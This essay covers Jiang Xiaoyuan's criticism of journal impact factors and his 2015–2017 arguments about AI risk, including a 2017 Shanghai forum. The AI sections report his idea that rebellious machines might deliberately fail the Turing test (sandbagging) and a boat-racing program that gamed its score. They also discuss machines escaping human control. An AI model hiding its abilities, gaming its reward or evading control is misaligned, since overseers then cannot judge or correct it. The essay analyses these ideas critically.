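Other researchers had already made the technical point. Arnold and Fowler (2010), a mathematician and a librarian at the University of Minnesota, cited 2008 work on how the classification of a journal's items changes its impact factor. Vanclay (2012), in *Impact Factor*, listed the mismatch between citing and cited documents among the measure's key limitations, but thought it minor and easy to fix. Jiang and Mu added the history of *Nature* and brought the point to an audience in China.

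Few people seem to have answered them directly. Zhu Daming's *学术评价方法的是与非* (2015) comes closest to a Chinese defence, though it discusses impact factors in general. Zhu concedes that judging a paper by its journal's impact factor is crude, but sees some sense in it because journals with high impact factors attract many submissions, accept few and review them fairly strictly. One can also defend the magazine half of *Nature* without mentioning citations, since much of it explains the research papers to readers from other fields. In July 2016, *Nature*'s own editors published an editorial calling for changes to how journals use impact factors and warning that relying on metrics as a yardstick can be dangerous.

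Jiang has a good answer to Zhu in Han Chunyu, a little-known biologist who reported a new method of gene editing in 2016. Han's paper appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*, a sister journal of *Nature* with an impact factor of 43. He became vice-chair of the provincial science association, and the province promised 200 million yuan for research. Other laboratories then could not reproduce the result. Strict review had not caught the problem, and the officials had relied on the journal's reputation. A disputed paper like this can help its journal, because every rebuttal counts as a citation.

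Sun Zhouxing, a philosopher who edited Tongji University's journal, was the invited respondent at the 2017 lecture. He mostly agreed with Jiang but went further, arguing that nobody should measure the humanities by citations at all, since a modern philosopher does not make Plato obsolete. He also had a grievance, because the Chinese citation index for the humanities and social sciences had dropped his journal a month earlier, after he refused to join a ring of journals that cited each other.

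Jiang was more willing to compromise. He remembered a time when a few eminent scholars decided who got promoted. They could be unfair, but everybody knew whom to blame for a bad choice, whereas nobody can be blamed when a committee adds up impact factors. Still, he did not want to go back. He thought China could keep using the impact factor until it found something better, as long as the calculation was fully public. He also wanted scientists to publish first in Chinese journals. Otherwise, he argued, Chinese taxpayers pay for the research, pay foreign journals to print it, and pay again to read it.

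In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to rely less on papers in journals covered by Garfield's index. Jiang and many others had argued for something similar, but no evidence links the decision to him. The argument was spreading, and a few months later Eurasia Review's *Debunking The Myth Of SCI And Impact Factor* described *Nature* as an "amphibious" journal with eighteen columns, only three of them academic.

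Jiang does not object to amphibious journals. He told 澎湃新闻 that Chinese publishers could learn from the model, and that China already had a *Nature* of the humanities in 读书 (*Dushu*), a monthly whose editors choose every article without an editorial board or double-blind review. *Dushu* had published some of his work on the impact factor.

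## How did Jiang come to write about AI, and what did Jiang say?

Jiang's reading of *Nature* also led him to AI. By April 2015 he and Mu had just finished translating an anthology of the journal's science fiction, which included about ten stories about AI. Liu Liyuan (2015) writes that most of those ten have absurd endings and implicitly express worry. Liu's 文汇报 article, *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗？* ("Is AI humanity's Terminator?"), quotes Jiang at length.

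Jiang explained the gloom by saying that Western science fiction writers and frontier researchers seemed to have an unwritten rule that fiction should question the research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. Liu infers that the fears probably have some basis. But writers who set out to imagine bad futures will be able to do so for any technology. Ten gloomy stories are useful to a historian because they show what people close to science were worried about. They are poor evidence that the worries are right, so Jiang needed arguments that did not depend on the stories.

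Jiang also reportedly held a dialogue with Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, in 2007, though this is unconfirmed. If it took place, Jiang was showing a public interest in science fiction eight years before the anthology.

### Could a machine surpass its makers?

In 2015, Jiang disagreed with researchers who argued that AI imitates people and an imitation can't outdo the original. He replied that no theorem proves this, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. This answers the objection but doesn't show that machines will overtake people. Jiang claimed little more at the time than that machines were still a long way behind and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. He nevertheless called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing.

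Jiang saw speed as part of the danger. Writers on the subject distinguish weak AI, which handles particular tasks, from strong AI, which matches general human ability, and superintelligence, which surpasses it. Jiang thought the step from weak to strong AI might take decades. For the step from strong AI to superintelligence, he cited forecasts of two to thirty years, and he expected people to begin losing control before it was complete. He illustrated runaway growth with *Lucy*, a film about a woman whose brain develops far beyond the normal range, though the film gives no reason to expect such growth.

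Jiang thought the internet made AI more dangerous. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had limited intelligence because their computers had to fit inside their bodies. A machine connected to the internet would not have this limit, since it might control thousands of computers. It would not even need a body, because it could order parts and have them assembled.

Jiang also described a small experiment of his own with a board-game program on his computer. The program studied strong players' games over the internet and improved until Jiang won fewer than one game in five. He then found a Ming dynasty line of play that the online databases lacked, and his win rate rose to 70 per cent. A programmer could fix this by adding a rule that the program should learn from any opponent who keeps beating it. Jiang knew of no program that had come up with such a rule by itself, but said that one that did would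 be frightening, and that people might not notice until it was too late.

Li Jie, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati whom Liu also quotes, thought this could not happen, because a machine learns only within a program that people write. Within a year AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, had beaten the former world champion Lee Sedol. It had learned partly by playing against itself, so it could find moves that were in no database. But its designers had chosen that way of learning, so AlphaGo did not pass Jiang's test or overcome Li's objection.

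Jiang's most original idea was that machines planning a rebellion would agree never to pass the Turing test, so as not to alarm anyone. A machine passes the test if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. To fail deliberately, it would have to recognise the test, know what a human answer looks like, and see an advantage in giving a worse one. Safety researchers now call such deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Jiang's point is that although passing shows ability, a machine that fails might be either unable to pass or hiding that it can. This also limits his argument, because a failed test is no evidence that a machine is hiding anything.

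Jiang then published two essays with much less cautious titles than the 2015 remarks. The first, in 文汇报 in 2016, was titled "Why AI is bound to threaten our civilisation" (为什么人工智能必将威胁我们的文明). The second, in the journal 探索与争鸣 (*Exploration and Free Views*) in 2017, was titled "AI: a technological fire that threatens human civilisation" (人工智能：威胁人类文明的科技之火). Editors often write titles, but Jiang used similar language in person that summer.

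### The forum of July 2017

On 8 July 2017 Jiang argued the case with Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and Lin Longnian, who studies the brain at East China Normal University. They spoke at a public forum that 文汇报 had organised for an audience of about 300, and Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan, ran the discussion. Artificial intelligence was in the news because an improved AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, six weeks earlier.

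Wei opened with a lecture on what AI still could not do, which 文汇报 (2017) printed on 19 July. Wei said a computer could easily solve a pair of equations but would fail if someone put the same problem in words: a cage of chickens and rabbits has 10 heads and 30 legs, how many of each are there? A Chinese program had just scored 105 in the mathematics paper of the university entrance examination, and Wei blamed the lost marks on questions written in ordinary language.

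Wei did not think AlphaGo changed this, because Go has a finite board, exact rules and a huge stock of recorded games, unlike most problems in life. The field also had a bad forecasting record. Turing had expected programs to pass his test by 2000, and the computer that could beat a chess master arrived about thirty years later than predicted.

Jiang's case began with jobs, so it did not depend on machines becoming much cleverer. AI experts usually answer fears about unemployment by saying that new technology destroys old jobs and creates new ones. But Jiang said the same experts also predict that AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs, and asked whether the new jobs are part of that 90 per cent.

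The figure presumably refers to jobs that exist today, so new ones could in principle fall outside it. Past machines each did a narrow range of things, so the people they replaced could move to other work. But a machine that could do nine jobs in ten would probably learn the new ones too, perhaps faster than the redundant workers could. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was more reassuring two days after the forum, as Zhu Yehua (2017) reports in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, a survey of the debate. Wang said that where AI was really in use, workers had not lost their jobs but had moved to supervising and checking it. That may describe 2017 well enough, but it doesn't answer Jiang, who was asking what happens when AI can do the supervising.

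A manager in the audience described a solar panel factory in Hangzhou that went from more than 300 workers to 80 after installing robot arms. Wei pointed out that many factories wanted machines because they could not find enough workers after migrants went home for the Spring Festival. Jiang thought local governments should consider robots if they improved production technology, but should not encourage them merely to cut costs.

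Jiang next argued that mass unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable. Some people expect a life without work to be comfortable or creative. Jiang replied that the unemployed would also have unlimited time to accumulate grievances, and he doubted that existing institutions could cope. This is plausible, though much depends on whether the unemployed have an income, and Jiang gave no reason why the instability could never be reversed. He then went straight to AI destroying humanity, which leaves out a step. Angry unemployed people might bring down a government, but that would not give an AI the goal of killing people or the ability to do it.

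Lin did not accept that extinction was certain. Lin gave a 50 per cent chance that we would wipe out the machines and a 50 per cent chance that they would wipe us out, but offered no basis for these odds. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone would want to develop the machines.

Jiang then pressed Wei on driverless cars. One of Wei's slides had mentioned that when such a car causes an accident, there is nobody to convict under the law, and Jiang asked what Wei was going to do about it. Wei admitted that researchers understood such dangers poorly and would go on developing the technology anyway. As an example, Wei said that a car's camera can mistake other red and green objects for traffic lights. To avoid this, engineers could put every traffic light online, so that the car uses its GPS position to look up the right light and check its colour. Anyone who hacked the site could then change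 the signal and cause a crash, but Wei said a designer would want to try the method because nobody had tried it before.

Jiang told Wei that he had long compared AI to raising a tiger, and that someone always replied that the tiger was still small and a long way from eating people. He thought people should consider the danger before deciding to keep a tiger. Wei replied that as long as a risk is small or controllable, researchers think more about whether something is possible.

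The tiger comparison turns Wei's lecture into an argument for Jiang's side, because if AI is still weak, it is still easy to stop. But everybody knows what a tiger cub grows into, and in 2017 nobody knew that about AI. Wei's best reply would have been that most of the things people worried about had turned out to be harmless. Even so, not knowing whether AI will become dangerous is a reason to find out early.

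### Why China should build it anyway

Jiang said that science used to look endlessly beneficial, but its harms were growing, so people should stop some technologies at the source. Lin answered that if China stopped, American and British scientists would speed up, and China would fall behind and other countries would beat it, as they had a century earlier.

Surprisingly, Jiang agreed. He said that if we don't do it, others will, and he brought up Einstein. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in support of an atomic bomb because Nazi Germany was working on one, and late in life he signed a declaration calling for a ban on nuclear weapons. As Jiang tells it, Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had supported it only because he had to.

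Jiang's book *今天让科学做什么* ("What should science do today") sorts science and technology into four classes. He described two of them at the forum: controversial work that nobody needs to do, and controversial work that China has no choice but to do for now. He put AI in the second. He said the Americans were keenest on military AI, and that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs and one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

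So the call to stop some technologies at the source did not apply to AI, at least not yet. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because one can think that everybody should stop and also that it would be foolish to stop alone. The comparison with the atomic bomb fits only part of Jiang's case, though. A country's own bomb may deter an enemy from using one, and military AI might work in the same way. But a Chinese AI does not protect Chinese workers from unemployment, and if machines are likely to escape human control, a second country building them adds to the danger. Einstein's example also complicates the argument, because the German project turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and a race can start because each side overestimates the other.

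An agreement binding all the competitors would solve this problem, but Jiang did not develop this idea at the forum. Wang Yanyu (2020), of the institute Xi helped set up, gives a discouraging example in *人工智能风险研究*, a study of AI risks. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers and developers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons.

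Lin also argued that the people who use science, not the scientists, cause the harm. This defence works for a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, but it is harder to apply to Wei's traffic lights. The hacker would be to blame for the crash, but surely so would a designer who had foreseen the attack and built the system anyway. And if an AI chose its own actions, there might be no user to blame.

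Wei did accept that there should be a limit, and suggested that the law, which already restricts cloning, should also stop AI research short of human consciousness. Jiang repeated his idea that a machine with bad intentions might fail the Turing test on purpose. Lin then predicted that conscious robots would be a major field and that every country would invest heavily in it.

Wei's line is also hard to draw because nobody knows how consciousness arises physically, as Wei acknowledged during questions from the audience, listing it among the great unsolved problems of science. A law against conscious machines would forbid something that inspectors don't know how to detect. It might also forbid the wrong thing. Wang thinks machines that wake up and decide to rule us are a matter for philosophy, and worries instead about machines that change their own goals or form new ones. Machines may cause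 harm even without doing that. In one of Wang's examples, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly for points, catching fire and crashing into other boats. The program, which nobody would call conscious, was pursuing the score its designers had given it.

Somebody in the audience asked whether people and machines could evolve together instead. Jiang objected to that too, calling merging a gentle way of eliminating us. He said that we know who we are by our memories, and that memory implants were among the first things people discussed when they talked about merging with machines. Anyone with an implanted memory, he said, might no longer know who they were.

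### Films and forecasts

Jiang took many of his examples from films and television. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, argues in *阐释的偏差* (2022) that science fiction films mislead the public about AI. The article does not mention Jiang, but the objection applies to his use of such examples. According to Xu, algorithms are dull to watch, so film-makers turn AI into a character. Actors are cheaper than real robots, audiences sympathise with anything that looks human, and a story needs conflict.

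Xu finds three mistakes in how films portray AI. First, it usually looks human, although most real AI has no body. Second, it often sees everything, like the computer in *I, Robot* that decides to kill some people for the good of the rest. Xu objects that calculating fast isn't the same as understanding the world, and that this computer treats people only as consumers, ignoring that they also produce. Third, AI in films talks fluently and has feelings, while real programs of the time could at best recognise a feeling in someone's face.

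Jiang did not make the mistake about bodies, since his worst case was a disembodied machine on the internet. The criticism about the all-seeing computer applies more to him, because his picture of a super-brain that commands thousands of machines comes from films and television. But his arguments about jobs and about rivalry with the United States do not come from films. Xu comes close to the second argument, writing that the real worry about autonomous weapons is that one country might get too far ahead of others, rather than that machines might turn on everybody. Sceptics also draw on films. When Wei proposed a legal limit at consciousness, both of his examples were films, *I, Robot* and *A.I.*, and Xu criticises both.

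None of Jiang's statements here is later than 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, and he may have changed his mind since. Of the forecasts, Wei's account of AI's technical limits has dated worst. By the end of 2026 any leading chatbot could solve the chickens-and-rabbits problem, and one model could do many kinds of work unrelated to Go. Wei had thought closer imitation of the brain was the most promising route, but these systems came from deep learning, which Wei considered only loosely related to how brains work. Xu's article appeared three months before ChatGPT, and its claim that chatbots could not cope outside their prepared topics was soon out of date.

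The cautious predictions in Liu's 2015 article were no more accurate. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's institute with a background in computing, expected that within thirty-odd years computers would be able to help an ordinary person make tolerable decisions, such as which kind of savings account to open, but it took less than ten.

Jiang was right not to rely on AI's limits at the time, and Lin was right that countries would race to develop it. But the mass unemployment that Jiang expected to come first had not happened by the end of 2026. In *现实的引力与想象的边界* (2026), a panel discussion held that March, the investor Mi Lei said AI was already replacing many jobs, including some of the work of scientists. Liu Cixin, also on the panel, expected people to hand over repetitive tasks first and important decisions later.

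Consciousness is still as hard to legislate about as it was in 2017. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) that AI did not yet have consciousness in the human sense but already behaved in some ways as if it did. Huang thought AI could improve itself and people would be unable to control the process, but did not want to exaggerate the danger. Huang thought people and machines might be able to live together, since people need food and machines need electricity.
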